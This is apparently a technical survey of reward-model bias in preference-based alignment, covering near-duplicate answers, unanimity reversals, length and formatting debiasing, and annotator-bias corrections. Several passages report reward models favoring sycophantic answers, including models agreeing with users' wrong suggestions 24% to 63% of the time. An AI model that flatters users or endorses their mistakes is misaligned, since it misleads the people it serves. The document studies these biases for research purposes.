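### Near-duplicate answers

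We have already seen near-copies change the order of answers by Borda count. In the health-question cycle, where the three answers tie, a single near-copy is enough. If the candidates include two versions of the reassuring answer, which users like equally, and all four candidates appear equally often, the Borda counts are:

| Answer | Three candidates | Four candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | 0.50 | 0.46 |
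| Thorough | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Reassuring (each version) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The thorough answer now has the highest reward because its weakest competitor is counted twice, even though two thirds of users still prefer the brief answer to it. Language models produce many paraphrases of their most likely answers, so the number of versions in the data partly reflects which answers the model tends to produce. Gölz and colleagues raise a similar concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots with the same kind of fit. The leaderboard shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often, which can affect the ranking.

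The weighted loss that counts near-copies less comes from *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025). To find the weights, we represent every answer as a point in a space where similar answers lie close together, draw points at random from that space, and assign each to the nearest candidate answer. A candidate's weight is the share of points it receives. Two near-copies split the points, so in the example each version of the reassuring answer gets half the weight and the three-way tie returns. If people's preferences change smoothly across the space, adding a near-copy barely changes any reward. Maximal lotteries need no weights to handle exact copies, but near-copies can still shift them, as Halpern and colleagues point out.

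Whether two answers count as near-copies depends on the developer's map of answers. A kind refusal and a curt one would be near-copies on a map that places answers by topic, but not on one that places them by tone. The same reward can therefore be unbiased under one map and biased under the other.

### Unanimous preferences that the reward reverses

A reward restricted to a weighted sum of features can reverse even a preference that every annotator shares, as we have seen. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a broad family of loss functions, including the logistic loss.

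Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the cause with a minimal example in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. The table below adapts their example with invented numbers. Every annotator gives detail a weight of 0.5 and accuracy a weight of 1. The reward model must learn its own two weights, whose squares must add up to one.

| Answer | Detail | Accuracy | Value to every annotator | Fitted score |
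|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| *b* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *c* | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

Everyone prefers *c* to *b*, but the model scores *b* higher. Answer *a* is far from the other two, and the surest way to lower the loss is to predict its wins confidently by putting nearly all the weight on detail. Answers *b* and *c* are so alike that ordering them wrongly adds little to the loss. Because the weights are limited, fitting the large differences leaves too little weight to order *b* and *c* correctly. The same reversal can happen without an explicit limit when annotators disagree about other pairs, because every confident prediction then raises the loss on some of the labels. In the 2024 proof, two groups disagree about almost every pair, and the fit reverses the one preference they all share.

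If each answer's score could be set independently, the problem would disappear, because an answer that everyone prefers to another always has the higher Borda count. The population has a well-defined ranking of *b* and *c*, but the method fails to recover it. This is a bias in the ordinary sense, and more labels won't remove it.

A somewhat more flexible model may not remove the reversal either. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it can still happen with polynomials of any fixed degree and with small neural networks that have one hidden layer. Whether it happens in the much larger networks that developers use is an open question. Those networks can fit almost any set of training labels, but early stopping and penalties on large weights still limit which functions they learn.

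One kind of repair replaces the loss with a voting procedure. Ge and colleagues (2024) build the ranking from the top down. At each step, they consider the answers that some weighted sum could rank next without reversing a unanimous preference, and choose the one that wins the most majority contests. The result respects unanimity and matches the majority's ranking whenever a weighted sum can produce it. But the method requires knowing which answer the majority prefers in every pair. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm that also accepts partial preferences and cycles. This algorithm reduces violations of unanimity and majority rule compared with Bradley-Terry training, but doesn't eliminate them.

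Hollender and Kraiczy instead keep the loss and change the data. If the differences between compared answers are spread evenly in every direction and are all the same size, no comparison can outweigh another. Under suitable assumptions, a weighted-sum reward then agrees with every unanimous preference, though it can still contradict majorities. Real answers won't be spread so evenly, but a developer could get closer to this condition by collecting more comparisons of answers that differ in unusual ways.

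They also argue that unanimity is more realistic when the voters are written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, than when they are hundreds of people. If one answer is better than another on all three principles, a reward model that scores it lower is clearly wrong.

### Learning more about each person

Many of these limits come from asking each person for only one comparison, or from discarding the record of who gave which label. If half of all votes go to B, everyone may be indifferent, or the population may be split into two opposed camps. Asking each person the same question twice helps distinguish these cases. Indifferent people whose two answers are independent will repeat their answer half the time. If half the population chooses B nine times in ten and the other half chooses it one time in ten, people will repeat their answer 82% of the time.

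Ge and colleagues (2026) prove a much stronger result for people whose utilities are weighted sums of an answer's features. With one comparison per person, a developer can learn the average utility of every answer, but not how unequally people benefit. With two comparisons per person, the developer can learn the whole distribution of preferences and then apply any rule, including one that favors equality. A single graded comparison, in which people also say whether their preference is strong, is also enough. Halpern and colleagues mention that developers could also get information by asking people to pick the best of three answers or by recording how long they take to decide.

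The result about average utility is consistent with the earlier finding that pooled votes don't reveal it, because the result relies on additional assumptions. Ge and colleagues assume that they can compare answers that differ in any direction, and they give everyone's list of weights the same length, which settles how to compare people. Without those assumptions, even two labels per person may not be enough to estimate average utility. In both the population with an average gap of +0.12 and the one with a gap of −0.12, people asked twice about the same pair would repeat their answer 58% of the time.

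The extra data also helps only if the rule uses it. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound on distortion still applies to Borda count and maximal lotteries when each person gives several comparisons, because both rules ignore which labels came from the same person. This is easy to fix, since many annotators already label hundreds of pairs and some datasets record how strong each preference is. But developers usually reduce this data to anonymous pairs.

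A developer who knows something about each user can also stop looking for one reward that fits everybody. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) trains a single policy whose responses depend on the user's groups, such as new users or users in a given country. Groups may overlap, and each gets the same worst-case guarantee that Nash learning gives to the whole population. The policy was tested on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. Under this policy, the worst-served group would have got 1.08 times as much utility from its best fixed choice. Under Nash learning, the figure was 1.28. The method works best when a group's members share a favorite. In the running example, it could give new users B and experienced users A, but 30% of new users' choices go to A, so the developer still has to decide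 how to combine preferences within each group.

### Incoherence or an unnamed rule

One could conclude that the users' collective reward doesn't exist. Average utility is undefined until someone decides how to compare different people's utilities, majority preferences can form cycles, and Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining individual rankings can meet a few modest conditions at once. On this view, calling a reward model biased relative to a population makes no sense, because there is no true collective reward to compare it with.

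The other reading is that "the users' reward" is like "the world's largest city". The phrase has no definite answer until someone says where a city ends, but each definition produces a figure that people can count. Most of the candidates here behave the same way:

| Target | What the developer must specify | Do pooled comparisons determine it? | Does it give each answer a score? |
|---|---|---|---|
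| Average utility | How to compare utility between people | No | Yes |
| Borda count | The answers that each answer competes against | Yes | Yes |
| Majority contests won | The answers that take part | Yes | Yes |
| Maximal lottery | The answers that take part | Yes | No, only a probability |

The second reading is right about Borda count. Once the developer names the population and the pool of competing answers, each answer's Borda count is a fact about those people, much like their median age, and a reward model's estimate of it can be wrong. Arrow's theorem shows that every rule has some unattractive property, which is compatible with each rule having a definite result. The charge of incoherence is more justified for average utility, because there is no number to estimate without a convention for comparing utility between people, and a survey of choices can't supply that convention.

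A developer who names a rule still has to justify choosing it. With 61% new users, Borda count puts B ahead by 0.02, and average utility with equal consistency puts A ahead by the same amount. Either choice does little harm when the margins are this small. The choice matters much more for the college-admissions chatbot, where Borda count drops the grant information that low-income students need. To defend that result, the developer has to explain why the number of people who find the information a nuisance should outweigh its value to the rest.

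## What methods that remove length, flattery and style effects take as the truth

Most published debiasing methods try to stop a feature of the answer, such as its length, a flattering phrase or bold text, from affecting the score, without addressing whose preferences to combine. Comparisons can't show how large the feature's effect should be, so each method needs a standard from another source.

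### The definition of a spurious feature

Researchers justify removing a feature by calling it spurious, and Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, define the term formally. Let $R(x,y)$ be the true reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ be measurable features of answers, such as length or the number of bullet points. Feature $i$ is spurious if, once we know the prompt and all the other features, learning its value doesn't change the true reward we expect:

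$$\mathbb{E}\big[R \mid x, \phi_1, \dots, \phi_K\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid x, \phi_j \text{ for all } j \neq i\big].$$

The true reward $R$ appears on both sides of the definition, so nobody can apply it without first choosing what counts as $R$. Length is not spurious if $R$ is the annotators' own reward and they favor the longer of two otherwise similar answers, but it is spurious if $R$ depends only on whether an answer is correct and correctness is one of the listed features. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that preference data doesn't fully determine which features are spurious, and they add that anyone who targets a feature for debiasing thereby declares it spurious.

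The result also depends on which other features are on the list. Suppose that the true reward depends on an answer's completeness, not its length, and that longer answers tend to be more complete. Length is then spurious if the list includes completeness, but relevant if it doesn't, because it helps to predict the true reward. Lamparth and colleagues describe length as partly informative, because extra words can add useful detail but can also come with hedging or flattery. Many methods treat all of length's effect as illegitimate, although their definition generally counts such features as relevant.

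Flattery raises another problem. In the running example, the user's claim is false, so an answer that endorses it can't be accurate. If we hold the prompt and the answer's accuracy fixed, agreement can't vary, and it would count as spurious under the definition only because there is nothing to compare. Lamparth and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that almost every answer has a counterpart that differs only in the feature in question. The assumption is reasonable for a phrase like "great question", which a writer can add to any answer, but it fails for agreement with a mistake.

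### Subtracting a feature's estimated effect

Many corrections are versions of one formula. The developer first scores a set of answers and finds the coefficients $g_1, \dots, g_K$ for which the weighted sum $\sum_k g_k \phi_k$ comes closest to the scores, measured by average squared error. The developer then subtracts the unwanted feature's share:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

Suppose a reward model adds 0.10 for every hundred words and 0.20 for every point on a completeness scale. Suppose also that length and completeness, each measured from its average, have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5. A regression on both features gives a length coefficient of 0.10. A regression on length alone gives 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20, because the length coefficient then includes part of the effect of completeness.

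In our example, answer B agrees with the user's mistake and has 300 words, while answer A corrects the mistake and has 100. B leads by 0.41. The correction based on both features lowers the lead to 0.21, and the one based on length alone lowers it to 0.01. After either correction, refitting the same regression to the corrected scores gives a length coefficient of exactly zero, so a developer who checks only that coefficient will always conclude that the correction worked.

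Whether the length-only correction is an improvement depends on which group's gap we treat as the truth. It introduces an error of 0.40 relative to the annotators, whose true gap is 0.41. It reduces the error from 1.50 to 1.10 relative to people who saw a fact-check, and from 0.61 to 0.21 relative to the whole user base. These two improvements are coincidental, since length is not why either group's gap differs from the annotators' in our example.

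### Separate scores for quality and length

Early methods trained the reward model to produce two scores. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 answers with a standard reward model and found that longer answers got much higher scores. The paper calls this contrary to human intent, on the grounds that length alone should not determine whether an answer is helpful and harmless. That is a weak reason to remove the effect of length altogether, since length may still deserve some weight even if it shouldn't decide the matter alone.

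Its remedy was a product of experts, in which two reward models jointly predict each choice. One is meant to capture the effect of length, and after training the developer uses only the other. ODIN, from 2024, used a single network with two scores on top. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) describes ODIN as splitting the reward into a quality score and a length score, then discarding the length score before training the policy.

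The labels can't determine how to divide the reward between the two scores, so the developer adds a penalty that does. Bu and colleagues use this one in their own method:

$$\big|\rho(q, L)\big| - \rho(\ell, L),$$

where $q$ is the quality score, $\ell$ the length score, $L$ the number of tokens in the answer, and $\rho$ the correlation across a batch of answers. The penalty is lowest when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score follows it closely. If complete answers are both better and longer, the penalty pushes some of their real advantage into the score that ODIN throws away.

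### Correcting the scores of a finished model

Other methods adjust the reward model's output without changing the model itself. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates the effect of length from the average score of answers of similar length, then subtracts it. For instance, if answers of about 300 words average 1.2 and answers of about 100 words average 0.8, the longer answer loses 0.4 relative to the shorter one. A refined version fits a smooth curve through the scores. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a small additional model to learn the curve.

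Subtracting the whole curve is right only if answers of every length are equally good on average. The main test of the 2024 method was RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with the better answer labeled. On average, calibration raised the scores of 33 reward models by 3.11 points, meaning they agreed with the labels more often.

Pooling answers to different prompts can also make the correction introduce a length bias, because comparisons between answers to the same prompt don't determine how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another. Suppose a model gives 5 to both a 100-word and a 200-word answer to a simple question, and 9 to both a 500-word and a 600-word answer to a complicated one. The model has no preference for length on either question, but a straight line fitted to all four scores rises by 0.94 per hundred words. After the developer subtracts that line, the shorter answer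 to each question scores 0.94 higher than the longer one.

Lamparth and colleagues found signs of this when they retested the 2024 method on five reward models. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, the average size of the pooled correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models tended to score shorter answers higher after the correction, and in three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before.

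### Removing directions and neurons inside the model

Two methods from 2026 intervene between the text and the score. Fein and colleagues start with correct solutions to school mathematics problems in a concise version, averaging 171 words, and a wordy version, averaging 477. They record the activations in the network's last layer for every solution and subtract the average for concise solutions from the average for wordy ones. Scaled to length one, the result is a direction $p$, called a probe, along which activations move as answers get wordier. For a new answer with activations $h$, they remove the movement along that direction before the model computes the score:

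$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p.$$

This correction uses the same subtraction formula, with the probe's reading in place of the word count. But Fein and colleagues use a different standard, requiring only that wordiness not affect the score when correctness is held fixed. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, the correction lowered the correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07 in an older model that favored wordy answers, and raised it from 0.27 to 0.31 in a newer model that penalized them. The second change would count as more bias under ODIN's penalty but less under Fein and colleagues' standard.

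Their method failed on sycophancy. They kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five models agreed with the wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. When the team removed a direction for agreement, the models became less likely to agree with mistaken users only if they also lost something else, such as agreement with users who were right. This is to be expected if accuracy is the standard, because whether agreeing is good or bad then depends on whether the user is right.

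*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) targets five features: length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. The method finds the neurons whose activity correlates most with each feature and fixes them at their median values, so they have the same values for both answers in a comparison. In the paper's example, a reward model narrowly preferred a long, formatted answer that attributed autumn colors to an invented hormone. After the intervention, it narrowly preferred the short, correct answer.

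A neuron that responds to length may also carry information about content, so they used 500 labeled pairs from RewardBench to choose how many neurons to fix for each feature. The benchmark's labels therefore determined how strongly each feature was suppressed.

### Training the model not to use the feature

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, change the training objective. They use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing helps to predict another, and maximize

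$$I(\text{predicted choice};\ \text{prompt and answers}) - \lambda\, I(\text{predicted choice};\ \text{feature}).$$

The first term amounts to the usual preference training. The second uses a small classifier, trained to predict from the reward model's internal activations which answer is longer, and penalizes the reward model when the classifier does well. Unlike a correlation penalty, this can also catch nonlinear relationships. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy on the labels the developer will give up, and its value can't be determined from the data. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) also adds a penalty meant to make the reward insensitive to length, and Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, add counterfactual pairs to the training data for the same purpose.

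In Li and colleagues' test, the correlation between length and score fell only from 0.53 to 0.47, though that was the lowest of the methods they compared. The case for some correction is stronger than usual here because the chosen answers in their training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones, so the standard model may have overrated length even relative to its own labels.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, assume that a few hidden factors generate each answer. They prove that, under certain conditions, a network can separate the factors that are statistically independent of an unwanted feature from those that depend on it. The reward model takes only the independent factors as input. They call these factors "bias-free" and note that they don't mean the term in its statistical sense. If the unwanted feature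 is length, the method also discards factors that depend on length, such as completeness.

Ng and colleagues also prove a result for developers who can't name the unwanted feature. It assumes that every annotator responds to all the factors that truly matter, and that no spurious factor influences everyone. If the annotators also vary enough, the factors they all share are the true ones. They acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a spurious factor that influences every annotator from a true one. In the running example, a liking for agreement would count as true if every annotator had at least a little of it. Accuracy would not count as true if even one annotator ignored it.

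Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, also avoid naming features in advance. Their network splits its description of an answer into a causal part, which alone determines the reward, and a non-causal part. A second component is trained to predict the annotators' choices from the non-causal part, and the network is trained to remove the information that makes this prediction possible. They report that the resulting reward model is less sensitive to length and sycophancy. But the only evidence of what is causal comes from the preference labels. If annotators consistently choose flattering answers, flattery helps predict the labels, and the training objective favors keeping it in the causal part. The method may remove features the network picked up by accident, but it cannot detect a mistake that the annotators share.

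### Biases that the researchers added themselves

Several of these methods did best on biases that the researchers had added to the data. Li and colleagues added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to one answer in some of their training pairs, more often to the chosen answer than to the rejected one. In the most heavily altered dataset, the phrase appeared in 80% of pairs and was in the chosen answer in 70% of those. They then added it to the worse answer in each test pair. A standard reward model's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 79.7%, while their model's fell from 87.2% to 86.2%.

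They also added pairs with identical wording and falsely labeled the version in bold or list form as better. Bold pairs made up only 0.7% of the training data and list pairs 1.4%, but a standard reward model preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. With the correction, the figures were 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the 50% they treat as ideal.

Ng and colleagues added the same flattering phrase to questions with known answers, and compared each method with a reward model trained on the unaltered data. At every level of bias, their own model's performance stayed within 0.05 of that model's, while a standard reward model's sometimes differed from it by more than 0.15.

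These experiments treat the unaltered labels as the truth, and by design the added phrase or formatting has no bearing on which answer is better, so the methods' central assumption holds automatically. Ordinary preference data, however, has no unaltered copy to compare with. The length and tone of ordinary answers are also related to their content, and some annotators find a list easier to read than a paragraph.

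### Reweighting the training data

If a reward model picks up a bias from its training comparisons, a developer can change how much each comparison counts. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, calculate the weights from a benchmark. They first train a reward model on the Skywork data and sample many slightly different versions of its parameters. For each training pair $z$ and each part of the benchmark, they then compute

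$$\chi_z = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[\text{loss on that part of the benchmark},\ \text{loss on } z - \text{average training loss}\big].$$

If the value is negative, versions of the model that fit the pair well tend to do well on that part of the benchmark, so giving the pair more weight should improve performance there. Finally, they solve for the weights that should produce a chosen change in the benchmark results and retrain the model with them.

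The benchmark, RM-Bench, presents right and wrong answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In easy pairs the right answer has the richer style, in normal pairs the styles match, and in hard pairs the wrong answer has the richer style. Wang, Donoway and Murfet aimed for worse results on the easy pairs and better results on the hard pairs. The table compares their results with those of Shinoda and colleagues, who tested their own method and the length curve from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* on two reward models, FsfairX and GRM.

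| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, uncorrected | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, length curve | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, neurons fixed | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| GRM, uncorrected | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM, length curve | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| GRM, neurons fixed | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
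| Gemma 2 9B, uncorrected | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted data | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |

Overall accuracy barely changed in any of these cases. The length curve and the reweighting mostly changed which pairs the models got right. A model that ignores style should do equally well on easy and hard pairs. By that standard, the length curve nearly removed GRM's style bias but overcorrected FsfairX, which then favored plain answers. Fixing neurons left both models' bias toward rich styles about as strong as before.

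The two teams also disagree about what counts as success. Shinoda and colleagues treat lower accuracy on the easy pairs as a harmful side effect and present avoiding it as an advantage of their method, while Wang, Donoway and Murfet made lower accuracy on those pairs part of their target. Any drop in accuracy is harmful if the aim is to pick the right answer as often as possible. But a model meant to judge content without regard to style should lose the part of its accuracy on easy pairs that came from style.

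Tests of the finished language model involve the same choice. Shinoda and colleagues trained Llama 3 on preference labels produced by GRM and had GPT-4 Turbo compare its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's own. When they subtracted a small penalty per character from GRM's scores before labeling, the trained model's win rate fell from 47.5% to 40.2%, but its length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.5% to 44.5%. Whether the penalty appears to have helped therefore depends on whether we accept the judge's preference for longer answers.

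### The standard behind each method

| Method | Feature removed | What it assumes | Reference point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate quality and length scores | Length | True quality is uncorrelated with length | A rule that length shouldn't count |
| Length curve | Length | Answers of every length are equally good on average | The same rule |
| Probe | Wordiness, expressions of doubt, position | One direction captures the feature and little else | Known correct answers |
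| Fixed neurons | Length and four features of style | The chosen neurons carry little information about content | Benchmark labels |
| Information penalty | Length, flattery, formatting | The better answer doesn't depend on the feature | A rule, or the unaltered labels where researchers added the bias |
| Hidden factors, feature named | Flattery, references to a topic | Nothing that depends on the feature matters | A rule, or the unaltered labels |
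| Hidden factors, feature not named | Whatever some annotators ignore | No spurious factor influences every annotator | What all annotators share |
| Causal and non-causal parts | Whatever doesn't help to predict labels | Whatever predicts the labels is causal | The annotators |
| Reweighted training data | Length and formatting | Style has no bearing on quality in the benchmark | The benchmark |

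Most of these methods rely on a standard the researchers chose, either directly as a rule or through a benchmark. None is designed to match the preferences of a defined population of users, and none involves asking better-informed people what they would choose. Using a chosen standard can be reasonable, but the papers often present the result as closer to what people really prefer, and that claim would need evidence about people.

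### When annotators want longer answers

Bu and colleagues tested how removing the effect of length changes a reward model's agreement with annotators. They used WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, and divided the pairs by whether the annotator had chosen the longer answer. They compared four reward models: a standard one, ODIN, one trained on data in which the longer answer won as often as it lost, and one using their own method, which corrects for length differently depending on the prompt.

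| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Errors when annotators chose the longer answer | Errors when they chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Length-balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Correction that depends on the prompt | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Both uniform corrections more than doubled the errors on pairs where annotators had chosen the longer answer. Bu and colleagues call these pairs "length-sensitive", but they sorted them by the annotators' choices, without checking whether the question called for a long answer. Any method that lowers the scores of long answers will tend to make more errors in this group and fewer on pairs where annotators chose the shorter answer.

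The drop in overall accuracy is better evidence. The error rates imply that annotators chose the longer answer in about 59% of pairs. Always picking the longer answer would therefore have matched the length-balanced model's accuracy and slightly beaten ODIN's. Annotators may have valued the length itself or the extra information that came with it. We can't tell which from the data, but either way, removing length made the reward model worse at predicting their choices.

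Defenders of length correction can reply that a good method should remove only unwanted length. A request to explain something to a five-year-old may call for more words than a question about what makes garlic spicy. Bu and colleagues' method therefore keeps both scores and combines them with a weight that depends on the prompt:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + w(x)\,\ell(x,y).$$

If B's length score exceeds A's by 0.40, length adds 0.40 to B's lead when the prompt's weight is 1 and 0.04 when it is 0.1. On questions from four online forums, including ones about cooking and legal advice, the method's reliance on length tracked people's ratings more closely than ODIN's did.

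The results support part of this reply. In all five combinations of dataset and base model, the conditional method predicted annotators' choices better than either uniform correction, but it beat the uncorrected model in only two. So a developer who wants only to match the annotators would often have done better without any correction.

The reply also makes the annotators' preferences the reference point. The network learns the weight $w(x)$ from the same labels as everything else, so "wanted" length means length that annotators rewarded on similar prompts. If they reward padding in answers to medical questions, the weight for those questions will be high and padding will still raise the reward. The method can stop a reward model from favoring length on prompts where annotators don't, but it doesn't correct the annotators' own bias toward length.

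Fein and colleagues use a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on annotators, but they acknowledge that the trade-off between length and correctness is harder to measure in open-ended writing. Suppose annotators prefer a 500-word condolence letter to a 200-word one. To call that preference a bias, a developer would need evidence that recipients want shorter letters, or a rule about length that the developer is willing to defend.

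## What methods that correct for annotators and samples take as the truth

A developer can also try to remove bias by correcting the labels or how it combines them. The simplest correction is to reweight an unbalanced pool. Other methods estimate each annotator's leanings, check cheap labels against trusted ones, change how groups' preferences count, or drop some annotators. Every method moves the reward toward somebody's preferences, and the papers don't always specify whose.

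### Separating each annotator's bias from the reward

If annotators differ in how much they like a feature, such as length, the developer can give each of them a number for that liking and estimate it together with the reward. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, do this for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy's own probabilities then imply a reward. In their model, annotator $k$ prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ with probability

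$$\sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2) + \theta_k\,(\delta_1 - \delta_2)\big),$$

where $\delta$ is 1 for an answer with the feature and 0 for one without it, and $\theta_k$ is the annotator's bias toward the feature.

They prove that when shared comparisons link the annotators, the votes determine the differences between the annotators' biases but not the average bias. This is because, as with the length term, raising every $\theta_k$ and lowering the reward of every answer with the feature by the same amount leaves all choice probabilities unchanged.

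In the running example, the feature is agreement with the user's mistake, which answer B has and answer A lacks. Suppose every new user has log-odds of 0.85 for choosing B and every experienced user has log-odds of −1.39. The votes show that new users' bias toward agreement is about 2.2 higher than experienced users', but each row below fits the votes perfectly.

| Assumption about the shared bias | New users' bias | Experienced users' bias | Reward gap, B minus A |
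|---|---|---|---|
| Biases average zero over the pool | +0.45 | −1.79 | +0.40 |
| Agreement earns no reward | +0.85 | −1.39 | 0 |
| The fact-checked gap is right | +1.95 | −0.29 | −1.10 |

A developer who has only the votes would naturally set the average bias to zero, which corrects toward the average annotator. Here that changes almost nothing, because the ordinary fit already gave +0.41. The correction would matter more if some annotators had labeled far more pairs than others, but it can't remove a preference for agreement that all the annotators share.

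BA-DPO can remove annotators' shared liking for a feature because it adds an assumption that doesn't come from their labels. By default, it leaves the shared liking in the bias terms, so the trained policy shows the feature about as often as the starting model did. The developer can instead set a target rate. Ferrara and colleagues call this choice normative and say that it can't be derived from the labels.

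To test the method, they signed answers with first names that suggest a gender and a race, and simulated 60 annotators who favored some names. In the smaller of two models, DPO raised the share of women's names from 50% to 96%, while BA-DPO kept it at about 55%. Across both models and both kinds of name, BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift. Using one bias number for all the annotators worked as well as using a separate number for each, since a policy's answers can't depend on who voted. The correction was weaker for race in the smaller model, where a third of the annotators leaned the other way. Their votes partly canceled the rest, so the pooled votes understated the average bias.

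With real annotators, DPO made the smaller model's answers 96 tokens longer, and BA-DPO removed about half of that increase. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that length has no natural target. Their starting model wasn't neutral either, because they had trained it on the answers that most annotators chose, so its usual length probably already reflected the annotators' taste.

### Correcting many cheap labels with a few trusted ones

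They also suggest setting the shared level with a few judgments from annotators known to be unbiased. Prediction-powered inference is a general method for using such judgments.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people who have seen a fact-check prefer the agreeing answer, across 10,000 prompts that contain a mistake. A language model judges all 10,000 prompts and picks the agreeing answer 40% of the time. The developer can afford fact-checked human labels for 100 prompts, drawn at random. On these, people pick the agreeing answer 27 times. The model picks it 42 times, including all 27 of theirs. The model's rate is 15 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 40% − 15% = 25%.

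| Estimate | Result | Typical random error | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap labels alone | 40% | 0.5 points | about 15 points |
| Trusted labels alone | 27% | 4.4 points | none |
| Cheap labels, corrected | 25% | 3.6 points | none |

The correction reduces the random error because the difference between the model and the people varies less from prompt to prompt than the people's choices do. For training, the developer applies the same idea to the loss:

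$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{trusted}} + \lambda\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{cheap, all prompts}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{cheap, trusted prompts}}\big).$$

The bracketed term averages to zero over repeated samples, so any $\lambda$ fixed in advance leaves the expected loss unchanged. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 uses only the trusted labels, and setting it to 1 gives the correction in the example.

This is unbiased in the textbook sense only for the loss. A reward gap computed from the corrected 25% still has the small bias that every estimate of log-odds has. The trusted labels define the true value, as the trusted comparisons do when checking length corrections.

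Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, give up unbiasedness on purpose. With the best choice of $\lambda$, the random error in the example falls to about 3.1 points, and no number of extra cheap labels can reduce it further. They therefore apply only a fraction $a$ of the correction, which leaves a fraction $1-a$ of the cheap labels' bias. With plenty of cheap labels, the expected squared error is lowest at

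$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + V},$$

where $B$ is the cheap labels' bias and $V$ the lowest variance an unbiased estimate can reach. In the example, $a$ is 225/(225 + 9.6) ≈ 0.96, which leaves 0.6 points of bias. If the bias were only 2 points and $V$ stayed the same, $a$ would be 0.29 and 1.4 points would remain. ABC-Align applies this trade-off to each training step and adjusts the fraction as training proceeds.

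One test on the Skywork comparisons kept 1% of the labels as trusted and simulated cheap labels by flipping a random 20% of the rest. ABC-Align's reward model matched 77% of held-out labels, compared with 70% for an unbiased method and 64% for the trusted labels alone. In another test, the cheap labels came from an untrained model that agreed with the trusted labels only half the time. ABC-Align still reached 71%, compared with 66% for the trusted labels alone, so part of its advantage probably comes from steadier training rather than information in the cheap labels.

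### Estimating a score that somebody has named

Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, choose the target before the estimator. They rank chatbots from people's votes and define each chatbot's score as a known function of the true preference probabilities, averaged over prompts. One such function is Borda count. Another gives the Bradley-Terry scores that come closest to the true log-odds. A third, rank centrality, gives the share of time a hypothetical rater would spend on each chatbot if they kept switching between chatbots according to those probabilities.

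The obvious method is to train a model to predict the probabilities and put its predictions into the formula, but then the model's errors carry over into the score. The debiased version uses the labels to estimate and remove those errors. For a simple share of wins, it is

$$\text{average of}\ \left[\hat\mu + \frac{S}{\pi}\,(Y - \hat\mu)\right],$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the predicted chance of winning, $Y$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $S$ is 1 if somebody labeled the comparison and 0 otherwise, and $\pi$ is the chance that somebody would. Suppose the model predicts 60% on each of 1,000 prompts, and each prompt had a 10% chance of getting a label. If the chatbot wins 52 of the 100 labeled comparisons, the errors add up to −8. Each counts ten times, so the estimate falls by 80/1,000 to 52%. If people label some prompts less often than others, errors on those prompts count for more. For more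 complicated scores, the method also weights each error by how strongly it affects the score.

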